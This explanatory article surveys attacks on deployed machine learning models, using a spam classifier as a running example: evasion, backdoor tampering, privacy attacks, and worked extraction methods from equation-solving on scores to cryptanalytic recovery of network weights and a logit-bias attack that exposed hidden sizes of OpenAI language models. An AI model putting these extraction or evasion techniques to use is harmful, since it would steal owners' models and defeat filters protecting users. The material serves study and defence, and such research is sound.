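# How deployed machine learning products expose their models to attack

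## How products put models and their answers within reach

In machine learning, an algorithm works out a program's rules from examples, instead of a programmer writing them by hand. The result is a model, a set of operations and numbers that turns an input (such as an email, a photograph or a question) into an output (such as a label, a probability or a paragraph of text). A company that builds a product on a model can put the model on the user's device, inside an app, a web page, an operating system or a camera's built-in software. This is called a shipped model, and the user has the model file. If the company instead keeps the model on its own servers, it is a hosted model, and users receive only its answers to requests sent over a network.

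Either arrangement helps an attacker. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning, and spam filters were among its earliest subjects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the field back to 1988 and credits two groups with showing in 2004 that altered inputs could fool the simple classifiers then used in spam filters. A small spam filter is also a convenient example because it fits on a page.

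### What a trained model consists of

Most models are functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of machine learning security, write such a function as h_θ(x), where x is the input, h is the structure (which operations happen, and in what order) and θ stands for the parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts θ to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and the right answers. After training, θ stays fixed and the product computes h_θ(x) for new inputs.

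Suppose the spam classifier knows 10,000 words. Each word i has a weight wᵢ, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of honest mail, and there is one constant b. For a given message, xᵢ is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. The classifier computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

and turns the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If p is above 0.5 the label is "spam". The structure is those two lines of arithmetic. The parameters are 10,001 numbers, which at four bytes each take up about 40 kilobytes. A large language model has the same two ingredients, with billions of parameters and a far longer list of operations.

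A model needs more than its weights to run. A weight of 2.0 in position 4,107, for example, means nothing without the vocabulary that ties the position to a word. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models inside phone apps, lists what a deployable model file holds: the structure, the trained weights, the operations, a specification of the inputs and outputs, and extras such as labels, vocabularies or tokenizers (which cut text into units). Other software converts the raw input into the form the model expects, and a runtime loads the file, sets memory aside and passes the operations to a processor or an AI chip.

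The whole model has to be present on the machine that runs it. A developer can encrypt the stored file, but the processor ordinarily needs the decrypted numbers to do the computation. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) therefore distinguishes theft of the stored file and its keys from theft at runtime, while a compromised process holds the decrypted contents.

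### Why a company ships a model or hosts it

The case for shipping a model is largely that it can run where the data is. Huang and colleagues point out that when a model runs on the phone, sensitive data can stay there, no time is spent sending it to a server, and the feature works without a connection. Microsoft also cites cost, freedom to choose the model, and sovereignty, meaning that an organization keeps its data and computing under its own authority. Size used to rule out shipping ambitious models, but it is now less of an obstacle. Google, for example, makes two variants of its Gemma 4 family, E2B and E4B, for phones. Our spam classifier could run on almost any battery-powered device, and users may well prefer a filter that doesn't upload their mail.

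Size is still a reason to host the largest models, which need more memory than any phone has. Hosting also lets the owner charge for each request, refuse a customer, and keep a competitor from copying the model file. Cloud providers often train on proprietary data and, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, would like to keep a model's structure and parameters confidential. A hosted model is also easier to update because there is only one copy to replace, which matters a lot for spam filters because spammers keep changing their wording.

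### The same classifier in four places

A classifier can ship inside a web page, for example as a script that checks a message before a contact form sends it. The browser has to download the model to run it, so every visitor receives the weights and vocabulary and can view them with the browser's developer tools. An attacker can save the page, disconnect from the network and test a million messages, while the site's log shows only one visit. This is the easiest shipped form to correct, because the owner can replace the model at any time and the next visitor will get the new one. However, the attacker's saved copy still works, and it remains a fair guide to the new version if the owner trained both on similar messages.

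When a phone app includes its model, the attacker can find the model in the installation package, often in a standard format such as LiteRT's .tflite or Core ML's .mlmodel. Some developers scramble or encrypt the file. Huang and colleagues describe two ways to obtain it, reverse engineering the app and copying the model from the device's memory. Researchers have also counted how many apps leave their models readable without either step. Once the attacker runs the model outside the app, nothing limits or records the attempts. The owner can publish an update, but users may delay installing it and the attacker need not install it at all.

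Suppose an office mailroom has a camera that photographs paper letters, reads the text and uses our classifier to sort out the advertising. The model is stored in the camera's firmware, the software on its own chips. To get the model, an attacker has to buy a camera and read its memory, or find the maker's update file and unpack it, which takes more skill than opening a web page. But the owner is in a weaker position here than in any other case. Microsoft warns that attackers may have physical access to devices in the field, and that disconnected devices cannot rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation. A camera that nobody updates keeps its original model for as long as it is in use. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems kept by an American nonprofit research organization, notes that an adversary may verify an attack once and then use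 it against many devices that run copies of the same model.

Finally, when the classifier runs as a cloud service, the attacker has query access but no model file. With an account, or just an email address behind the filter, the attacker can choose inputs, send them and see what comes back. Every attempt passes through the owner's machines, which can count it, bill for it, log it or refuse it, though a particular provider may not do any of this. The owner can also replace the model at any time without telling anyone, so a message that gets through one day may fail the next.

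Deploying a model in one form can remove the protection of another. If a mail company runs the same weights in its app and on its servers, hosting them doesn't keep them secret. An attacker can take the file from the app and test messages on their own computer, without contacting the server until a message is ready.

### What an attacker may want

A spammer who alters a message to get it past a classifier is practicing evasion, which means changing an input so that the model misjudges it. The altered input is an adversarial example if the change, often a slight one, causes the wrong answer. The spammer only wants the message delivered and does not care how the classifier works.

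A competitor might want the classifier without paying for the labeled mail used to train it or for each request. Model extraction is the recovery of a model's parameters, structure or behavior without permission. With a shipped model, this can be as simple as copying a file. MITRE describes an attacker extracting a hosted model by collecting its answers and using them as labels to train an imitation. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step toward another attack, because having the model makes more powerful attacks possible, so a spammer might also want to extract the classifier.

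Tampering means altering the model. The attacker usually needs the altered copy to reach other people, since someone who edits the spam filter on their own phone harms only themselves. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the attacker extracts the model from an app that recognizes traffic signs, builds in a backdoor (a hidden response to a chosen pattern), reassembles the app, and puts the pattern on real signs. But one altered copy on the attacker's own phone may be enough if the model protects the company from the user, as with a face check before a payment. MITRE's list of ways to tamper includes changing the weights, changing the structure and hiding malicious code in the model file. In July 2026 MITRE added a fourth, which is to rewrite the bundled templates used to build a language model's prompt, without changing the weights.

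A hosted model is much harder to alter, since the attacker must break into the server or influence the training. Attackers can influence the training if the owner keeps retraining the model on whatever data comes in. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016, attackers made several large attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier by sending millions of emails to the service.

The attacker's fourth goal is private data. If the owner trained our classifier on customers' mail, an unusual surname in the vocabulary is already a small leak to anyone with the file. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to infer private data from them. Membership inference tries to determine whether a certain record was in the training set, and model inversion tries to rebuild features of the training data from the scores, the probabilities that a model gives with its answer. MITRE grades a technique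 as "feasible" if the evidence comes from research settings, "demonstrated" if it comes from exercises on realistic systems, and "realized" if it comes from actual incidents. It grades model extraction through a service as realized, but both of these privacy attacks as only feasible. This suggests that the fourth goal is less well attested in practice than extraction, though such incidents would be easy to miss because a person whose record has leaked may never find out.

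Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks differently, by the property each attack violates. Evasion violates integrity. Extraction and the theft of training data both violate privacy, which they define broadly to include the model's secrets as well as people's. Tampering can damage integrity or availability. Other attacks target only availability, such as inputs designed to consume as much time and energy as possible. These make the service slow or expensive but serve none of the four goals.

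### Levels of access

How hard it is to attack a model depends on what the attacker can see. For example, a spam classifier might have a constant of −1.0 and weights of 1.2 for "free", 2.0 for "winner", −1.5 for "meeting" and −1.1 for "agenda", with all other words weighted zero. The spammer starts with a message that contains "free" and "winner", then adds harmless words to it.

| Weighted words in the message | Sum z | Score p | Label | Seen from outside a mail filter |
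|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, winner | 2.2 | 0.90 | spam | does not arrive |
| free, winner, meeting | 0.7 | 0.67 | spam | does not arrive |
| free, winner, meeting, agenda | −0.4 | 0.40 | not spam | arrives |

An attacker with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's structure and parameters, can work out the whole table without sending any test messages. A spammer with this access can read the negative weights directly and write a message that gets through on the first try.

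An attacker with black-box access can query a model but cannot see its structure or parameters. If the service returns scores, and adding "meeting" to a spam email lowers its spam score from 0.90 to 0.67, the attacker knows that the word helps. If the service returns only labels, the email is still labeled "spam", and "meeting" looks useless until adding "agenda" as well changes the label. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks score-based and decision-based, respectively, and describe the decision-based setting as more restrictive.

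The next level down is indirect access, where a product uses the model without showing its output. A mail filter, for example, delivers or blocks a message without telling the sender. A spammer needs a mailbox on the receiving side to learn which happened, and even then a missing message is ambiguous, because a rule about the sender's address may have blocked it before the classifier ran. Products can also reveal more than their designers intend. MITRE observes that this kind of access may expose details of the model or its inferences in logs or metadata. A filter that writes its score into the technical header of each delivered message raises its users' access by two levels.

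What an attacker knows about a model is separate from how directly they can feed it inputs, so these kinds of access don't form a single scale. Papernot and colleagues classify attacks by both in a table, where "through pipeline only", meaning that the attacker cannot feed the model directly, appears under both white-box and black-box attacks. For example, someone who has unpacked the mailroom camera's firmware knows every weight, but can influence the camera on the wall only through what is printed on a letter, and the lens, lighting and text recognition all affect what reaches the model.

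MITRE's ATLAS lists four forms of access in its "AI Model Access" category: full access, access through an inference API (which lets other programs send requests to a model), access through a product that uses AI, and access to the physical environment where the system collects its data. MITRE grades full access and the physical environment as demonstrated. It grades the API and product routes, which are the ones customers use, as realized, meaning that attackers have used them in actual incidents.

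In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify what attackers can do separately from what they know. They list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models, of which three are query access, control of the inputs at the time of use, and control of the model's parameters. The other three concern the training data, its labels and the source code. They grade attackers' knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box. For language models and other generative systems, they say explicitly that whether a developer releases the weights or hosts the model behind an API affects whether attackers have control of the model.

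The two schemes differ on how to classify an attacker who has copied our classifier out of an app. MITRE calls this full, "white-box" access, since the attacker knows the structure, the parameters and the set of labels. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in white-box knowledge, and give "the model and its parameters but not the training data" as an example of gray-box knowledge. The difference hardly matters for evasion, because the weights are enough, but it matters a good deal if the attacker wants the customers' mail in the training data.

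They also call black-box attacks the most practical kind, because these need only the ordinary interface, and say that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and serve mainly to test a system against the worst case. That seems right for hosted models but fits shipped models poorly. Papernot and colleagues had already noted in 2016 that companies were compressing models from their data centers and putting them on smartphones, where reverse engineering may give white-box access. However, reading the model is only part of an attack. Huang and colleagues find that many published attacks on phone models depend on strong assumptions about how the app is deployed.

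### What hosting takes away from the attacker

MITRE advises owners to consider serving models from the cloud, since putting them on devices can enlarge the attack surface. It also suggests preparing inputs there, so that attackers do not learn how the system turns a message into numbers. With the spam classifier in the cloud, outsiders can no longer look up the weight of "meeting".

Hosting hides h and the parameters θ, but the service must still return h_θ(x) for any x a customer sends, because customers use it to get answers. Each pair of message and answer carries some information about the parameters, in certain cases enough to compute them.

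An owner can limit the detail in the model's answers. MITRE recommends returning no more than the application needs, which may mean rounding the scores or withholding them. This moves the attacker one column to the right in the table above. It doesn't rule out every attack, because a mail filter still has to deliver or block each message, and the attack in the last row is possible in every column. Honest customers also lose detail, so a business can no longer pick out doubtful messages (say, those scoring between 0.4 and 0.7) to send to a human reviewer.

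The owner can also restrict access to the model's answers by checking identities, limiting queries for each account or device, and monitoring for suspicious patterns. These measures make extraction and trial-and-error evasion slower and more expensive. MITRE warns in the same entry that attackers may spread their requests, rotate accounts or use stolen credentials, and that limits may not help against attacks that need few requests or run on an offline model. Vassilev and colleagues similarly conclude that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries when these are used to defend against extraction.

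An attack prepared offline is hard for a host to detect. A spammer can train a classifier on public collections of email and use it as a stand-in for the target, called a surrogate. They have white-box access to the surrogate, so they can refine a message against it for as long as they like. Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another, which is called transfer. If the two classifiers have learned similar things, the message has a good chance of getting past the real filter. The host's log then contains only one email from the attack, and it looks like any other.

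Hosting does let a model's owner watch for attacks and respond to them, which the owner of the web-page script could not do. MITRE describes attacks that optimize an input through queries as generally less effective than white-box attacks and as needing more requests, and those requests may go to an interface that the victim is monitoring. But many products now send their requests to the same few large hosted models, and so have the same weaknesses. An attacker can look for a weakness through their own account and then use it against someone else's product.

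## What can be computed from a model's answers

How much an outsider can work out from a hosted model's answers depends on the kind of model, the detail in each answer and how freely the outsider can choose the inputs. For a simple classifier that returns scores, a few dozen queries can be enough to compute every parameter. Researchers have copied deeper neural networks from labels alone, but this took billions of queries.

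### Learning enough to get past a filter

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked what a spammer could learn about a spam filter by experiment, whereas earlier research on evading filters had assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, can submit any other message, and sees only whether it is blocked or accepted. The attacker also has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and any departure from it makes the message less useful to the attacker. The aim is to find the most useful message that gets through, which may require learning much less about the filter than copying it in full would.

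They studied linear classifiers, which, like our spam classifier, compare a weighted sum with a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker starts with the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the accepted message. At some step the label must flip. The feature changed at that step has a nonzero weight, and the direction of the change shows whether the weight is positive or negative. The attacker then moves to a point right beside the boundary between the two labels and measures how far each of the other features must change to flip the label again, with a shorter distance indicating a larger weight.

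Lowd and Meek proved that this method finds every weight, relative to the others, to any accuracy the attacker chooses. The number of queries is polynomial, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem. If it grew exponentially, each additional feature might double the number of queries.

### One equation per query

Cloud services used to return high-precision scores along with labels. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller company BigML all did this. For a classifier like ours, each score gives an equation for the weights and constant. Since p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), anyone who sees p can compute z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and z is the weighted sum. A classifier with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitably different queries determine all of them.

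Suppose the spam classifier uses only three words, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a constant (also called a bias) of −1. The attacker sends a message with none of the words, then three more messages, each containing just one of them.

| Message | Score p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of the words | 0.269 | −1.00 | b = −1.00 |
| word 1 | 0.731 | 1.00 | w₁ = 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 |
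| word 2 | 0.119 | −2.00 | w₂ = −2.00 + 1.00 = −1.00 |
| word 3 | 0.378 | −0.50 | w₃ = −0.50 + 1.00 = 0.50 |

An attacker can recover the whole model with four queries. Rounding the scores to one decimal place would make the recovered weights less accurate, but the attacker would still get about 1.7, −1.3 and 0.4, with the right signs and in the right order.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on classifiers of this type that they had trained on public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used, so copying a model can cost a few cents even if training it was expensive.

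The researchers also attacked live services, but only to copy models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, copying a model that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Copying one that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and cost fifteen cents. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. For the income model, Amazon's service converted the raw inputs before using them, for example by sorting numbers into ranges, and its documentation did not fully explain how. The researchers found the edges of the ranges by changing one input until the score jumped. Preparing inputs on the server, as MITRE suggests, made the attack take more queries but did not prevent it.

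BigML's customers could sell access to decision trees, which put an input through a series of tests that end at a "leaf" holding the answer. The score is constant within a leaf, so there is no equation to solve, but it often differs between leaves and can therefore identify which leaf an input reached. By changing one part of the input at a time and watching the score, the researchers reconstructed every test in a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves. This took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. Any customer who expected to buy more predictions than that would have saved money by copying the tree.

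The same paper shows that extraction can be a step toward another attack. A known method needed about 800,000 queries to a face recognition model to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training set. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed the faces from the copy, without querying the original again.

### Withholding the scores

Returning only labels is the obvious remedy, but an attacker can still use them to find points on the model's decision boundary. Suppose that the three inputs are now measurements that can take any value, positive or negative. With all three at zero, the label is "not spam". The attacker raises the first input to 4 and gets "spam", so the boundary lies somewhere between 0 and 4. Testing the midpoint halves that interval, and ten halvings shrink it to 0.004. Repeating this along the other two axes (in the negative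 direction for the second) puts the three crossings at 0.5, −1 and 2.

At each crossing cᵢ the weighted sum is zero, so b + wᵢcᵢ = 0 and wᵢ = −b/cᵢ. The weights are therefore 2, −1 and 0.5 times the unknown number −b. The attacker cannot find −b from labels, because a classifier with weights of 4, −2 and 1 and a constant of −2 labels every input the same way as one with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. A spammer does not need to know this common factor, since it affects only the scores. The attack takes roughly ten queries an axis, or about 35 in all instead of four.

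Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries it took to extract their own linear models without the scores. Lowd and Meek's method, which uses only labels, took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations with the scores. They needed fewer queries when they trained a copy on labels for inputs near the copy's own boundary, and it matched the original on over 99% of inputs after 827 queries. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, withholding the scores would have raised the cost of an average attack from less than a cent to about 20 cents.

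Returning only labels protects a model better if the inputs are words that are either present or absent, because an attacker can't vary them by small amounts. With three words there are only eight possible messages, and weights of 3, −2 and 0.5 with a constant of −1 give all eight the same labels as our original model. These weights are not a multiple of the true ones, but an attacker who sees only labels can't tell the two models apart. For large vocabularies, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

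However, a spammer doesn't need to answer that question. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts from an accepted message and makes it more like the ideal spam. At each step, it removes one difference between the two, or replaces two differences with a new one, and keeps the result if the filter still accepts it. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message has at most twice the minimum number of differences from the ideal spam, provided that all differences count equally.

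They tested the procedure on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. An attacker who could add or remove 1,000 common English words made a median of 25,000 queries and 34 word changes against the first filter, and 10,000 queries and 12 word changes against the second. Half the runs came within about 11% of the best possible message. But about 16% of the runs against the first filter and 28% of those against the second failed at the start, because swapping words between the two initial messages revealed no useful words. The experiment was a simulation. A real spammer would have had to send each query as an email to a test account, and 25,000 near-identical emails to one mailbox might well attract attention.

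### Networks built from switches

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. In the type that extraction researchers have studied most, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. This rule is called ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output, the network behaves like a linear function. When a unit switches, the slopes of that function change abruptly. Researchers call an input where this happens a critical point.

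The change in slope gives the unit's weights up to a common factor. Suppose a unit has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. The unit adds nothing to the network's output when it is off and 3(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) when it is on, so switching it on changes the slope along x₁ by 6 and the slope along x₂ by −3. The other units contribute equally to the slopes just before and just after the switch, so their contributions cancel when the attacker subtracts one slope from the other, leaving 6 and −3, which have the same ratio as 2 and −1. The position of the critical point then gives the constant on the same scale, because the unit's sum is zero there.

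To find critical points, the attacker follows a straight line through the input space, compares the slopes at its two ends, and keeps halving any stretch where they differ. But the change in slope doesn't show which side of the critical point the unit is active on. A unit with weights of −2 and 1 and a constant of 1 would produce the same change as one with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A wrong sign ruins the copy, but an unknown positive factor is harmless because the next layer's weights can make up for it.

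Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this into an attack on whole networks. They recover the first layer, calculate its outputs themselves, and then treat the rest as a smaller network. They compare the task to breaking a cipher by choosing messages and studying their encryptions. They argue that it would be surprising if neural networks resisted this kind of attack, since cryptographers took decades to learn how to design ciphers that do, while the people who build neural networks mostly aim for accuracy.

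Their largest target had 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 100,480 parameters, and recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. They extracted it in under an hour with about 3 million queries (2^21.5), and the copy's output was never off by more than about 2^−25. A network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries. The signs limited the method, because the attacker generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and each additional unit doubled the number of combinations.

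*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search over combinations of signs with a separate test of each unit's sign. The attacker nudges the input at a critical point in a direction that affects the chosen unit strongly and the others only slightly. A unit that is on tends to pass the nudge through to the output, while one that is off blocks it. Repeating this at about 200 points averages out the noise. The target network sorted small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes and had eight hidden layers of 256 units, with about 1.2 million parameters. A 256-core computer found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes, whereas the older approach would have had to search 2^256 combinations in each layer.

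That run recovered only the signs, however, so the figure of 1.2 million describes one step of an attack and not a complete theft. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier methods for recovering weights fail in deeper networks for reasons other than the computation required. For example, the equations an attacker collects may not contain enough information to fix every weight. The same work repaired these problems and extracted three trained networks from start to finish. Each had eight hidden layers only 8 or 16 units wide, for a total of about 7,000 to 25,000 parameters.

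### Copying a network from its labels

If a service returns only a label, such as "dog" or "car", the attacker can't measure slopes or detect most critical points. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found a way to locate some of these points in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). The boundary between two labels is flat as long as no unit switches, and it bends where it meets a critical point. An attacker can follow the boundary, look for bends, and work out the weights from the angles. An earlier label-only attack, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), had to guess the signs, so its experiments went no further than four hidden units. The new method avoids the guessing, and Carlini and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters.

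*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) qualifies this result, arguing that the extraction does not always take polynomial time, because some units almost never switch and an attacker may have to search for a very long time to catch them doing so. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, add that for trained networks, the 2024 work used a white-box program, which read the units' states directly, to test its method of finding signs. The 2024 team later ran every step from labels alone, but on an artificial network whose weights they had chosen to suit the test.

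Ito and colleagues then carried out the whole attack on trained networks, using only labels. Their targets had 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 units. They recovered every unit except those that were off nearly all the time, and the copies gave the same label as the originals for at least 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures. The smaller networks took about 5.3 billion queries each and the larger ones about 106 billion, which a provider would very likely notice. At Amazon's 2016 price, the queries would cost over $500,000 for each smaller network and over $10 million for each larger one, though the networks had only roughly 14,000 parameters.

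*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes the step that identifies which bends belong to the same unit several orders of magnitude faster, and extends the method to LeNet-5, a small image network. This saves computing time, but nearly all the queries in Ito and colleagues' attack went into the earlier step of finding the bends. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with image networks whose structure the attacker doesn't know. Researchers have also started to propose defenses, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack on one.

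Most of these attacks rely on assumptions that few products meet. They usually assume that the attacker knows how many layers and units the model has, can submit any numbers as inputs, and faces a small ReLU network that computes with high precision (typically 64 bits). The methods depend on changing an input by tiny amounts, but an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels of brightness per color, so the smallest step may skip over several critical points. The attacker's freedom to choose inputs matters just as much. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Blum and Rivest that, when the list of inputs and outputs is fixed in advance, even deciding whether some three-unit network fits it is NP-complete.

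In 2020, Carlini and colleagues expected that later work could relax most of their assumptions, and it has relaxed some. The only assumption they called fundamental was that the network uses ReLU or another activation function made of straight pieces. Asselineau and colleagues presented a paper at the Crypto conference in August 2026 on extracting networks with other kinds of activation functions.

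### The hidden width of a language model

These methods don't work on large language models, which take in tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts. These models are also far larger and contain components that the methods can't handle. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore attacked the last layer first in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

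To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector g. The final layer multiplies g by a matrix W, which has one row for each token, so the scores are s = Wg. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand.

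Every list of scores is thus a linear combination of the same h columns of W. If the attacker sends n prompts and puts the resulting lists side by side in a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. Because H has only h rows, the rank of Q can't exceed h, no matter how many prompts the attacker sends. With enough prompts, it will almost always reach h.

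For example, suppose a toy model with four tokens answers three prompts with the scores (1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (2, −1, 1, 5). The third list is the second minus the first. If every further list is also a linear combination of the first two, the hidden size h is 2. The attacker also learns the last layer's weight matrix W, up to an unknown h × h matrix, because any h independent lists, placed side by side as columns, equal W multiplied by that unknown matrix.

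Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of others. The researchers therefore measured how much each independent direction contributes and looked for a sudden drop. In Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th direction.

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned all the raw scores. But OpenAI's interface showed the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. An attacker could push four tokens at a time into the top five by adding a large bias to each, compare them with a fifth reference token, and repeat this for the whole vocabulary.

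With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on the company's own models. For under $20, they recovered the final layers of ada and babbage and found their hidden sizes, 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these sizes and asked the researchers not to publish them.

The researchers had warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to their web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI did so on March 3, 2024. Both companies restricted requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. The attack then takes more queries but is still possible, because an attacker can adjust the biases until a token only just becomes the model's top choice, then infer the token's score from those biases. The best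 version of this approach needed 3.7 queries for each score, compared with a quarter of a query before. Anthropic's models were never exposed because its interface had not offered the bias setting.

The attack is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI had already retired ada and babbage when the paper came out, and the paper reported no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. It also described extending the method to the rest of the model as unlikely, because a single nonlinear step between two layers is enough to break the rank argument. The extraction papers of 2026 don't extend it either, as they still deal with small classifiers. A competitor who wants a language model's abilities rather than its weights can more easily train another model on its outputs.

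### If a shipped model could be perfectly disguised

No general method can scramble every program so that users can run it but learn nothing except its answers, which is the protection the owner of a shipped model might want. The computer scientist Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved this in 2001. They constructed programs that reveal a secret to anyone who holds a working copy, however scrambled, while someone who could only send queries would have practically no chance of finding it. These programs can take another program as input, so the holder of a copy can feed it to itself. Someone with only query access has no code to feed it.

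Barak and colleagues' programs were artificial, so the theorem does not rule out a very good disguise for some useful family of models. But even a perfect disguise would be pointless for our three-word classifier if the program showed its scores, because four answers would be enough to work out everything the disguise was meant to hide.

Disguising a larger model could still hide something, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2020 that their attack applies to "obfuscated models made public" as well as hosted ones, because it uses only the answers. As with any shipped model, the attacker would also face no bill, rate limit or log. Ito and colleagues' 5.3 billion queries would be expensive and conspicuous on a server, but on a network of that size they amount to roughly 70 trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in minutes. Even if the disguise made the model a hundred times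 slower, the attack would take hours.

The precision and size limits would still apply, so the weights of a large model, or of one that computes with coarsely rounded numbers, might stay secret for now. But a spammer who only wants to get a message past the filter doesn't need the weights, and could test unlimited messages against the disguised copy.

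## Experiments that fool hosted models through queries

Since about 2016, researchers have tried to get wrong answers out of commercial hosted models, mostly by altering pictures. Pictures are convenient because each consists of thousands of numbers, and each number can change by an amount few people would notice. Researchers usually set a limit, written ε, on how much any one number may change. On the common scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), a limit of 16 is about 6% of the range.

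An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "dog" for a photograph of skiers. Targeted attacks are harder, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

An attacker can alter a picture efficiently by using the gradient, which lists, for each number in the input, how much the model's score would rise if that number rose slightly. An attacker with white-box access can compute the whole gradient at once. One with only query access has to use another model's gradient, estimate the gradient from the model's answers, or use a method that doesn't need it.

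### Borrowing the gradient from a surrogate

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a surrogate on the target's own labels. Their attacker sends a small set of inputs to the target and trains the surrogate on the labels it returns. The attacker then shifts each input in the direction in which the surrogate's answer changes fastest and has the target label the shifted copies too, which helps locate the target's decision boundary. Surrogates trained on random noise learned nothing useful. Each round of shifting doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. Finally, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to make adversarial examples and sends them to the target.

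Their first target was a network hosted by MetaMind, a company that automatically trained models on data its customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and received a classifier with about 95% accuracy, without learning anything about its structure. They built one surrogate from 150 other digits in the same collection. It was only 81% accurate, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. A second surrogate, built from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop's trackpad, was only 67% accurate, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's model. An inaccurate surrogate can therefore still produce effective adversarial examples, provided that its decision boundary is close to the target's.

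The same team attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. With 800 queries to each, they made Amazon's model misread 96.19% of 10,000 altered digits and Google's 88.94%. They used the queries to train the surrogate, and could then create new adversarial examples without further queries. But these were easy targets, because the pictures were 28 pixels square, any wrong digit counted as a success, and each pixel could change by 30% of its range.

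The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks, decision trees and several other types of classifier. A surrogate for a very large model is harder to train. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that only a handful of companies could train one to imitate GPT-3, and that it would be easy to trace who had done it.

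### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the service returns scores, an attacker can measure the gradient directly by querying the model twice for each number in the input, once with the number raised slightly and once with it lowered by the same amount. The difference between the two scores gives the slope for that number. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so a full two-sided estimate takes 301,056 queries for each step of the attack, and an attack usually takes many steps. At $2.40 per thousand queries, a price that the image recognition company Clarifai charged in 2018, each step would have cost about $720.

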